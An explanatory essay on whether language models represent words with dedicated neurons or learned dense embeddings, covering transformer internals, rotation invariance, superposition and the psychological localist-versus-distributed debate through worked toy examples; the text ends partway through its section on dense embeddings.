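# One neuron per word or learned dense embeddings: how large language models represent words

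## How a language model turns words into numbers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each item on a fixed list comes next. The network only does arithmetic, so the text has to be converted into numbers first, and the final numbers have to be converted back into text. Asking how a model represents a word means asking what the numbers in between are, and whether any single one of them corresponds to that word alone.

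The simplest way to represent words as numbers is to give each word, or each group of related words, its own neuron, a number that is large when the word is present and zero otherwise. Today's models instead pass long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and most of those numbers are nonzero for every word. Researchers still find single neurons inside these models that respond to recognizable things, but they disagree about how common such neurons are and how much of the model's computation they account for. They disagree partly because the word "neuron" is used loosely. The easiest way to make its meaning precise is to follow one word through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

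### From a word to a row of numbers

A language model works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, often with tens of thousands of entries or more. Each token has an index, its place in the list. The model's first step is to replace this index with an embedding, a learned list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token at the model's input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the embedding as one row of a large matrix that has a row for each token in the vocabulary.

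A toy model with four words and two numbers per embedding is enough to show the arithmetic. The values here are invented, whereas a real model learns them during training.

| Index | Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | dog | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | slept | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A one-hot vector has one place per token, with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 elsewhere. To multiply the one-hot vector for "dog" by the embedding matrix, scale each row of the matrix by the matching entry and add up the results:

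0·(0, 1) + 0·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) + 0·(0, −1) = (1, −1)

The multiplication leaves the third row unchanged and multiplies the other three by zero, so multiplying by a one-hot vector is equivalent to looking up a row. The proofs in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) use the multiplication, with the input text written as a matrix of zeros and ones. Working software skips the multiplication and fetches the row by its index, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues describe in *SliceGPT* (2024). The one-hot units are therefore part of the algebra but usually aren't stored in the computer's memory. This difference doesn't affect what follows.

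### From the embedding to the next word

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector's length is the same at every layer of a model, and ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

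Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also "feed-forward block") works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one weight matrix to get a longer vector, puts each entry of that longer vector through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. With h for the stream vector, A and B for the two matrices, b for a list of constants and σ for the nonlinear function, the block turns h into

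h + σ(hA + b)B

A neuron is one entry of σ(hA + b). Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come straight after an elementwise nonlinearity (one that acts on each entry by itself) and call other numbers "units" or "dimensions". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same restriction and explicitly excludes the entries of the residual stream. Each neuron has a column of A, which determines what it responds to, and a row of B, which determines what it adds to the stream when it is active. According to Elhage and colleagues, a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

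We can give the toy model a single neuron with input weights (1, −1), a constant of −1, and ReLU as its nonlinear function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For "dog", the sum is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) − 1 = 1, so the neuron's activation is 1. For "the", "cat" and "slept", the sums are −2, −1 and 0, so the activation is 0. We have therefore built a one-word neuron by hand. With output weights of (1, 0), it changes the stream at "dog" from (1, −1) to (2, −1) and leaves the stream at the other three words unchanged.

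The unembedding matrix follows the last layer and has one column per token. Multiplying the stream by a token's column gives that token's score, called a logit. A final function, softmax, then turns all the logits into probabilities. In the toy example, the columns are (0, −1) for "the", (−1, 1) for both "cat" and "dog", and (2, −1) for "slept". The stream (2, −1) then produces logits of 1, −3, −3 and 5, and "slept" gets about 98% of the probability. Without the neuron, the logits would have been 1, −2, −2 and 3, and "slept" would have had about 87%.

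The 87% comes from the embedding and unembedding alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers, which goes directly from embedding to logits, can learn only which token tends to follow which, and that every larger transformer also contains this direct path. The path seems to help predict pairs that no grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A language model has one unit for each token in its vocabulary at the input, and again at the logits. A token is not always a whole word, since a word missing from the vocabulary is split into several tokens. Both ends have this shape by design, so it tells us very little about how the model represents words. The question of whether a model uses one neuron per word or dense embeddings is about everything between the input and the logits.

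Between the embedding and the unembedding, the phrase "the vector for *dog*" becomes imprecise. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling the residual stream an embedding, partly because they believe it often has space set aside for information about other tokens. In the wide models they measured, embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, leaving most of the space for whatever the layers add. Halfway through a model, the vector at the position of "dog" may hold information about the word, its neighbors and the topic, along with a partial prediction of what comes next.

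### Local, distributed, dense and sparse codes

A list of numbers, or units, can represent items such as words in a local or distributed code. In a local code, one unit stands for one item. In a distributed code, an item is a pattern over several units, and each unit helps represent several items. Codes also differ in how many units are active at once. A code is dense when most are active and sparse when few are.

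Local versus distributed and sparse versus dense are separate distinctions, though people often treat "local" as meaning "sparse" and "distributed" as meaning "dense". A one-hot vector is both local and sparse, and a learned embedding is both distributed and dense. But the logits are local and dense, because each belongs to exactly one token and, in the toy example, all four are nonzero. A code can also be distributed and sparse, for instance if "dog" switches on units 2 and 7 out of a thousand while "cat" switches on units 2 and 9. This last combination matters for MLP neurons, because finding that few are active at a time does not establish that any of them stands for one thing.

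Gurnee and colleagues compare three ideas from neuroscience with what researchers see in language models. Local coding holds that some cells respond to very specific stimuli (a famous example is a cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston). Sparse coding holds that a small subset of cells represents a feature, and population coding holds that the response of a whole region does.

### Rotating the residual stream

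In the toy embeddings, the first number marks animals: it is 1 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 for "the" and "slept". If we rotate all four embeddings counterclockwise by 45 degrees, the first number becomes −0.71 for "the", 0 for "cat", 1.41 for "dog" and 0.71 for "slept", so it no longer separates animals from the other words. But the model behaves exactly as before if we also rotate the neuron's input and output weights and the unembedding columns by the same angle. The embedding of "dog" and the neuron's input weights are now both (1.41, 0), so their dot product is still 2, and subtracting 1 still gives an activation of 1. The logits are also unchanged.

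This holds for any width. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and let Qᵀ be its transpose, which undoes it, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Replace the embedding matrix E with EQ, every matrix A that takes its input from the stream with QᵀA, every matrix B that adds to the stream with BQ, and the unembedding matrix U with QᵀU. The stream is now hQ where it used to be h. Inside the MLP block,

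σ(hQQᵀA + b)BQ = σ(hA + b)BQ

The neurons receive the same numbers as before, and the block's output is the old output, rotated. Adding it to the stream gives the old sum, rotated. At the end QQᵀ cancels again, so the logits are the same. Ashkboos and colleagues prove this by stepping through the whole forward computation, including attention. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) give a compact version in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* and stress that the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and comes back only after it.

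Transformers rescale the stream before or after each block, which can complicate a rotation. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the subtraction into the neighboring weights, which leaves the output unchanged, and then rotate.

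The result has a practical use in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking trained models. It rotates the stream so that the directions with the least variation fall on their own coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B this way and kept 99% of its score on tasks given without examples. *Independence Tests for Language Models* proves the same invariance, which can also be misused because someone can rotate a model's weights and the change will generally be undetectable from its outputs.

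If a rotation can remove the animal unit without changing anything the model does, the unit depended on the choice of axes. "One neuron per word" is therefore hardly a meaningful claim about the coordinates of the residual stream. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, contrary to what the theory predicts. The paper confidently rules out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. The finding is compatible with the theorem, which establishes that different networks can compute the same function but does not determine which of them training produces. Stream coordinates are therefore not quite arbitrary, though an artifact of the optimizer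 is a weak reason to expect one of them to represent a word.

### Why the MLP block has fixed axes

Neurons are different because rotating a vector before applying ReLU, then rotating it back, can change the result. ReLU replaces negative entries with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating it clockwise by 45 degrees instead gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

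An MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the result depends on where the axes are. This means one cannot rotate the neurons before the nonlinearity and undo the rotation afterwards without changing the output. Ferrando and colleagues point out that when two weight matrices follow each other with no nonlinearity between them, one can insert a rotation and its inverse and the output stays the same. With a nonlinearity, one can still reorder the neurons or, if the function is ReLU, multiply one neuron by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. Neither operation mixes two neurons, so each keeps its identity. MLP activations are therefore said to have a privileged basis.

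In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that among newer models, Llama 3 uses a gated MLP block and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLP blocks of which only some run for a given token. A gated block computes two numbers for each neuron, applies the nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. This multiplication is also elementwise, so the axes stay fixed. But the product can be strongly negative, so the usual rule that a neuron fires when its activation is positive (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*) covers only half of what the neuron does.

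A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but it does not guarantee a clear answer. Both Gurnee and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues claim only that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own.

### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

A neuron's lack of a clear meaning may have three different explanations, which researchers often confuse. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish them in an appendix. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is French", and treat it as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of units.

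A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if it is active exactly when one feature is present. A feature has a distributed representation if its direction combines several neurons, which may be 2 to 5 neurons, 10 to 20% of a layer, or the whole layer. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Studying one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, and studying one feature can show that it is distributed. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, so a conclusive demonstration has to identify more features than the layer has neurons.

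The three do not always occur together. The toy embeddings have two numbers to represent two features, so there is no superposition, but after the 45-degree turn each number mixes both features. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons in which each neuron stands for one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic and the layer represents 200 features, but each feature needs only one neuron, and the rest of the model can use context to determine which of the neuron's two features is present.

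On their account, superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not, in turn, imply superposition. They call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. Whatever the cause, a neuron that fires on unrelated words is evidence against one neuron per word.

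### Three claims about neurons

"One neuron per word" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be worth nothing for another.

Taken literally, "one neuron per word" means that each word has its own MLP neuron, which is active whenever that word is present and at no other time. The hand-built "dog" neuron meets this definition within its four-word world. A neuron that fires on every "dog" but also on many other inputs does not meet it, nor does one that fires only on "dog" but misses most occurrences. A model in which forty neurons together recognize "dog" would not fit the claim either, even if all forty fired only on "dog".

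The claim that each neuron represents a group of words is looser than the claim that each represents a single word. A toy neuron with input weights (1, 0) and no constant would be active for "cat" and "dog" and inactive for "the" and "slept". It is hard to decide what counts as a group. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron for knives, forks and spoons faceted and one for dice and poetry polysemantic, but they concede that the line between related and unrelated is currently subjective. An ingenious observer can find a theme in almost any list of words, so the claim is meaningful only if the observer chooses the group before looking at the neuron, or if the description correctly predicts the neuron's response to words not yet tried.

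In a model with one neuron per concept, neurons are not tied to particular words. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they allow that some concepts may have no human name. A neuron for Python code or French text would represent such a concept and be active across thousands of different tokens. The toy model could not contain such a neuron, because its stream holds only the current token and a concept of this kind depends on context.

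The word "bank" shows how the literal claim, one neuron per word, differs from the conceptual claim, one neuron per concept. A neuron for the word should be active in a sentence about a loan and in a sentence about a river. A neuron for the concept of a financial institution should be active in the first sentence, inactive in the second, and active again at "lender", even where the word "bank" does not occur. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues use, activity is not enough for either neuron to count as standing for something. Changing the neuron's activation must also change what the model does with that word or concept.

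## The case for one unit per word

Psychologists proposed one unit per word long before anyone built a large language model. Supporters call this position localism. They build models of human reading and memory in which a word such as "time" has its own unit, and a few of them think the brain has such units too. Their main opponents, in the parallel distributed processing (PDP) tradition, explain thought with networks in which each unit helps represent many things.

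### Word units in a model of reading

The interactive activation model, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981, recognizes printed four-letter words. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) describes its three layers. The bottom layer has units for the strokes that make up letters, at each of four positions. The middle layer has a unit for each letter at each position, or 104 units for the English alphabet. The top layer has one unit per word. The "time" unit has connections from T in the first position, I in the second, M in the third and E in the fourth, so it gets its strongest input when all four are present.

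In a simplified version of recognition, each word unit scores one point for every letter in the right position. Given BLUR, the "blur" unit scores 4, "blue" scores 3 and "time" scores 0, and the highest score identifies the word. The actual model uses graded activations and makes the word units compete, but BLUR also partly activates "blue" in that model.

Plaut and McClelland use the model to show that a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of items. The word TIME activates four units in the letter layer, each of which also helps represent other words (TAME and TOOK also start with T). So the letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words.

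They also distinguish activity from knowledge. The model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of one unit, and without that unit the model could no longer recognize TIME as a word. Its activity can still look distributed. BLUR activates both "blur" and "blue", so several units respond to one word, and the "blue" unit responds to more than one word. It is therefore hard to establish whether a code is local just by recording which units are active.

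### What Page's localism claims

Mike Page, a British psychologist, set out a general version of the position in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000). He defines localist models as those that contain local codes, whether or not they also contain distributed ones. The interactive activation model qualifies even though its letter layer is a distributed code for words. Page opposes the view that models should have no local codes for the things they are meant to explain, such as words in a model of word recognition.

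*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) defines a model as localist for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it. Several units can represent the same word, so a brain could lose one without losing the word. A unit can also respond to other words, but it must respond to them less strongly.

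Page's definition is weaker than the literal claim, which rules out any response to other words. A unit with an activation of 1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fog" fits Page's definition but not the literal claim. The weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test.

Page illustrates the difficulty with a study that Abbott, Rolls and Tovee published in 1996. They recorded 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and estimated that N such neurons can distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50% accuracy, which is about 7 faces for 3 neurons and 110 for 13. They took this exponential growth as strong evidence of a distributed code, because with one neuron per face the number of faces should grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

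Page disagrees, arguing that a cell for his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a picture of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell would help distinguish the two pictures while standing for neither person. Page also simulated a localist network for recognizing faces, and it reproduced the pattern in the monkey data. If he is right, the recordings are not evidence for or against local codes.

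Two commentaries on Page's 2000 article point to limits of the approach. Shastri (2000) credits him with dispelling several myths about localism, but objects that his model does not address how to represent events, situations, actions and plans. *Localist network modelling in psychology* (2000) observes that localist models of complex behavior need intricate structures designed by hand. A network that learned local codes by itself would partly answer this objection, and Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for one.

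### Bowers's argument

Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, includes himself and Page among "a few oddballs" who want researchers to take single-unit codes seriously. (A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that stands for one thing, such as one's grandmother.) Across several papers, his argument is roughly as follows:

1. Some neurons in the brain respond very selectively to one familiar thing.
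2. People can keep several words in mind at once, including words they have never met before.
3. When a network holds several overlapping distributed patterns at once, the mixture is often ambiguous.
4. Local codes avoid this ambiguity, and networks trained to hold several words at once learn them.
5. The brain may therefore have selective neurons for the same reason.

If correct, the conclusion would mean that localist models are biologically plausible and that local codes have an advantage on some tasks, but it would not establish that every word has its own unit.

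### Selective cells

The evidence for the first premise goes back to 1969, when Charles Gross and colleagues reported a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex that responded to images of hands. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) reports that Gross was at first nervous about calling it a "hand cell". Dozens of similar reports followed, including the one about the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

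Nobody seriously disputes that such neurons exist, but researchers disagree about whether each one stands for a single thing. Plaut and McClelland discuss a 1992 study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces, and point out that it might have responded to other faces if the experimenters had shown them. They also cite an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that each familiar thing activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. The region has about a billion neurons, so each thing would activate about 2 million of them, and each neuron would respond to perhaps 50 to 150 things. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* adds that experimenters seem to find selective cells too often, since testing a small sample of cells with a small set of pictures should rarely turn up a dedicated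 one.

Bowers (2017) replies with a model that has a dedicated unit for each of about 30,000 words, where each unit responds above its resting level to around 50 words. The DOG unit also responds somewhat to LOG, FOG and JOG. So a unit can respond to about 50 words and still stand for only one. This seems right, but the words that activate the DOG unit all look like "dog". The comparison with real neurons would be much stronger if the 50 to 150 things that activate a real neuron were also similar to each other.

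Selective neurons may also contribute very little to recognition. *Grandmother cells* (Thomas and French, 2016) describes recordings of 219 neurons from a monkey that was sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. A computer program used the recordings to identify which kind of picture the monkey had seen, with 83% accuracy. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference, while leaving out 49 more broadly tuned neurons made the program much less accurate. However, the researchers left these neurons out only of the analysis, so the result doesn't show whether the monkey relied on them. None of the 57 responded to every picture in its preferred category, either, so a localist could reasonably deny that they were tree cells.

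Most of this evidence is also about people, hands and trees, so it bears more directly on whether neurons stand for concepts than on whether each word has its own neuron. The case for one unit per word depends mainly on the argument about ambiguity and on evidence from artificial networks.

### The superposition catastrophe

Suppose a memory with four units has to store names. The table gives each name a distributed pattern over two units and, for comparison, a local code. The patterns are invented, but three of the names come from an example in the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014).

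| Name | Distributed code | Local code |
|---|---|---|
| RACHEL | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| MONICA | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| JOEY | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| PHOEBE | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A single name is easy to read off in either code. But if the memory holds two names by adding their distributed patterns, RACHEL and MONICA give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do JOEY and PHOEBE, so you can't tell from the sum which pair is stored. The local code gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for the first pair and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the second. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called the distributed code's loss of information the "superposition catastrophe". It concerns several items present at once, so it is not the same as the superposition of features in a language model.

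The argument does not apply equally to all distributed codes. If the memory only had to store RACHEL and MONICA, adding their patterns would be harmless. A network can also use what it has learned about likely combinations. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut built a network in 2006 that recalled lists of letters, and argued that it resolved ambiguous mixtures by favoring the most likely sequence given its training. Bowers and colleagues object that this strategy should fail for new words, which are never the most likely answer, whereas people can easily repeat "blip, blap" after hearing it once.

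### When networks learned selective units

Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis tested the idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014). They trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in a single set of hidden units. Each hidden unit responded to many words when the network had to hold one word at a time, but the network learned units for single letters and single words when it had to hold several words at once. For example, one of its 200 hidden units responded selectively to "cot". The number of selective units increased with the number of words the network had to hold.

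In their 2015 study, Bowers and colleagues tested whether this also helps with new words. They built 1,000 possible words by combining one of 10 beginnings, one of 10 vowels and one of 10 endings, each with its own input unit. A network with 200 hidden units learned to recall lists of up to nine words, taken from either 30 or 300 of the possible words. After training on 30 words, it recalled lists of familiar words but failed badly on new ones, whereas after training on 300 it recalled new words very well.

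To find out why, they presented all 1,000 words one at a time and gave each hidden unit a selectivity score for each letter:

selectivity = (lowest activation for a word with the letter) − (highest activation for a word without it)

A unit that is fully active for every word with K and inactive for every other word scores 1. A unit whose weakest response to a word with K is 0.8 and whose strongest response to any other word is 0.1 scores 0.7. The measure is strict because a single exception can greatly lower the score.

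Only the network that had learned lists from the large vocabulary had units that scored above 0.1. Its 33 selective units covered 23 of the 30 letters (the researchers counted vowel pairs such as "ea" as letters). Networks that learned the same 300 words one at a time had no selective units. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, the list-trained network still had units for 14 letters. Five repetitions gave the same overall pattern. This is fairly good evidence that having to hold many possible words at once can produce local codes.

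Bowers and colleagues then removed the selective units one at a time. On average, removing a unit selective for a particular letter made the network fail on about 25% of the words containing that letter and almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between units. Removing one unit for "i", with a selectivity of 0.42, made the network fail on every word with an "i", while removing another, with a selectivity of 0.99, had no effect. Other units for the same letter may have compensated in some cases, but the network also worked without its only selective unit for "x". A unit's selectivity was therefore a poor predictor of how much removing it would affect the network's performance.

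The 2015 study supports local codes, but it is weak evidence for one unit per word because its units stood for letters. Letter units let the network represent new words, which are new combinations of familiar letters. The network also had only 200 hidden units, so it could not have had a separate one for each of its 300 training words.

It is also unclear how much of the argument carries over to a transformer. The recurrent network had to fit a whole list into one set of hidden units. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it can store "Rachel" and "Monica" without adding their vectors together. One position may still need to hold information about several words, but training probably favours local codes less strongly.

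### Arbitrary mappings

Another possible reason for local codes is that similarly spelled words can have unrelated meanings. Distributed codes tend to give similar inputs similar patterns, which is inconvenient if "cat" and "cot" have to produce very different outputs. A separate unit for each word would avoid this overlap. Vankov and Bowers (2017) tested this idea in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, using networks that processed one item at a time.

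They first trained networks to connect random patterns of zeros and ones with other random patterns. They varied the size of the hidden layer, the number of pairs and the share of active inputs, and trained ten networks under each of 36 conditions. None learned a local code, even when the researchers lowered the selectivity threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Assigning ten different inputs to each output made no difference.

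Vankov and Bowers did find some local codes when they used 400 photographs of 40 people. When each photograph had its own output, the network still learned no selective units. When all ten photographs of a person shared an output, about six of the 500 hidden units became selective for particular people. They conclude that arbitrary mappings put only weak pressure on networks to learn local codes, and admit that they can't explain well why the photographs gave a different result from the random patterns.

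In all of these studies most hidden units were not selective, and Vankov and Bowers describe the result as a mixture of local and distributed codes. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, Bowers (2017) extends the argument to larger networks, mainly ones that recognize images, and reports that researchers have often found selective units in them. He is arguing against the PDP claim that all knowledge is distributed, which a few local units are enough to refute. A code with one unit per word would need a local unit for every word in the vocabulary.

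### Units for groups of words

If single words do not have their own units, groups of words might. *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation* (Coltheart, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of local unit. A grandmother cell responds to one particular physical object, such as one's own grandmother or car, while a gnostic unit responds to all members of a category, such as all elderly ladies or all cars. Bowers uses "category" for both, and Coltheart objected in a comment on Bowers's blog post that a grandmother is a single thing, not a category.

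It is not obvious where word units fit. Plaut and McClelland say the "time" unit represents a class, because it responds to every printed instance of the word. On that view, a word unit is closer to a gnostic unit, and a unit for a group of words is a broader unit of the same kind. The face network partly supports this broader version, since it learned units for people, each covering ten photographs, and none for individual photographs.

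A unit that represents a group of words, though, cannot distinguish the words within that group. If each word belongs to exactly one group and "cat" and "dog" share one, the network needs something else to represent the difference between them. Class-based language models, an older statistical method, handle the same problem by predicting the class of the next word and then the word within that class.

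Alternatively, a word could belong to several groups, so that "dog" activates units for animals, pets and things that bark. This combination could identify "dog" uniquely, but the code would no longer have one unit per word. "Dog" would be a pattern over several units, each of which also helps represent other words. This code is local for groups and distributed for words, just as the letter layer of the interactive activation model is local for letters and distributed for words.

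### Which things get a unit

Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that localists have not specified what the units stand for. A unit for one's grandmother sounds reasonable, but a unit for the piece of toast that Bowers ate on a particular morning does not, since he saw it only once and must have recognized it from experience with other toast. So some units have to stand for classes. But the members of a class also vary. Toast, for example, differs in its bread, how brown it is and what is on it. Wherever the localist stops adding units, further distinctions will matter in some contexts, and a single unit cannot represent them.

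A localist could instead give every piece of toast its own unit and let all those units contribute to recognizing the next piece. Plaut and McClelland reply that the knowledge would be spread over many units, which localists deny.

Bowers answers that the theory covers only familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for a specific tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the activity of other neurons across the visual system can account for how that tulip looks. This is a reasonable answer to the toast example, and it gives localists a usable rule that a thing gets a unit if it is familiar and a person can identify it. Words are a harder test because many are familiar in several ways at once. The answers below apply Bowers's rule to cases he does not discuss in these terms.

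If every distinction a reader can make deserves a unit, the word "bank" gets one for its spelling and one for each meaning, such as a riverbank or a financial bank. But readers can also tell the bank as an institution that raised its rates from the bank as a building with a broken door, so it is unclear where the list of units ends.

Readers can tell "run" from "ran" and also know that they are forms of the same verb. That suggests a unit for each form and another for the verb, which is more than one unit per word.

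New York is a familiar city whose name combines two familiar words. The rule gives the city a unit, along with "new" and probably "York". The same reasoning seems to apply to thousands of other common phrases, and familiarity comes in degrees, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

Graded responses help with misspellings. With the scoring rule used earlier, TIMR gives "time" three points out of four, which is a good match. But TIEM gives "time" two points and "tied" three, so the wrong word scores higher. This happens because the rule ties letters to fixed positions. A localist can keep the word units and use a more flexible code for letters.

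Bowers says that nobody claimed there were individual neurons for unfamiliar words. A new name must therefore begin as a combination of letters, sounds or other parts, and can get its own unit only after it becomes familiar. This is consistent with Page's view that local and distributed codes can coexist, but it also means that word units alone cannot represent every word. The problem is worse for a language model because its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. It cannot set aside a neuron for a name that first appears in a prompt, yet it must be able to use that name a few words later.

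The localist reply works well for unfamiliar things and misspellings, but less well for words with several forms or senses. This makes "one unit per word" hard to test until someone specifies the list of words. I don't think it refutes localism, because a theory can be vague about its units and still be right that some exist.

A language model has such a list, its token vocabulary, but the list does not follow any theory of words. "Bank" is typically one token whatever it means, "New York" is usually two, and a misspelling may be several. Page and Bowers are also making claims about human cognition and the brain, and their arguments do not amount to the separate and much stronger proposal of giving every word its own neuron inside a large language model.

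## The case for learned dense embeddings

The main argument for dense embeddings is that they can represent similarity between words. If similar words have similar vectors, part of what a model learns about one word carries over to the others. In a network with one unit per word, the units for "cat" and "dog" are no more closely related to each other than either is to the unit for "Tuesday".

The idea comes from the PDP tradition that Page and Bowers argue against. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) accept that a local code, with one unit per entity, is the most straightforward scheme and is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of its knowledge. They suspect that because this scheme seems natural, many people have simply assumed that local codes are best. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*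 (1986) proposed distributed codes for concepts. No one showed that the idea worked on ordinary text at a large scale until the early 2000s.

### Generalizing from one sentence

In the early 2000s, the standard language models were n-gram models, which estimate the probability of the next word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words, usually two, in the training text. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different ten-word sequences, so most long sequences in new text never occurred in training. For these, an n-gram model falls back on shorter sequences that did occur.

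This lets it handle new sentences, but it still treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated. Suppose the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". Bengio and colleagues want training on it to make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, because each word plays much the same role as its counterpart in the first sentence. The sentences differ in six places, so choosing either word at each place gives 2^6 = 64 sentences. One training sentence could therefore raise the probability of 63 others.

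Their model gives each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a vector of 30 to 100 learned numbers. It joins the vectors of the last few words end to end, passes them through a hidden layer, and computes a probability for every possible next word. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs in the input. Training adjusts the vectors and the rest of the network together.

### One training step in each code

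In one-hot space, the dot product of any two different words is 0 and the distance between them is √2, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "Tuesday". Learned vectors can put some words closer together than others, as in the invented embeddings below.

Suppose the training text contains "cat slept". For simplicity, let the score for "slept" be the dot product of the current word's vector with a weight vector w, which starts at zero. Training raises the score by adding a small multiple of the vector for "cat", (2, 1), to w. If the multiple is 0.1, w becomes 0.1·(2, 1) = (0.2, 0.1). The vector for "dog" is (2, 0), so the score for "slept" after "dog" is now 0.2·2 + 0.1·0 = 0.4, even though the text contained nothing about dogs.

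| Current word | Embedding | Dot product with "cat" | Change in score for "slept" | Same change with one-hot vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| dog | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change for any word is 0.1 times its dot product with "cat". With one-hot vectors, that product is 0 for every word except "cat", so the step changes only the weight leaving the "cat" unit.

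The embedding of "dog" does not move during this step. In the network that Bengio and colleagues trained, each step updates the vectors of the words in the input and the weights that all words share, and leaves every other word's vector alone. "Cat" and "dog" therefore have to become similar separately, and they do so because similar words tend to follow them. Say "cat" starts at (0, 1) and "dog" at (0, −1), which gives a dot product of −1, and w for "slept" is already (2, 0). Whenever "slept" follows one of these words, training adds 0.1·(2, 0) to that word's vector. After ten such steps each, the vectors are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their dot product is 3. (A real step also takes the competing next words into account, which this sketch leaves out.)

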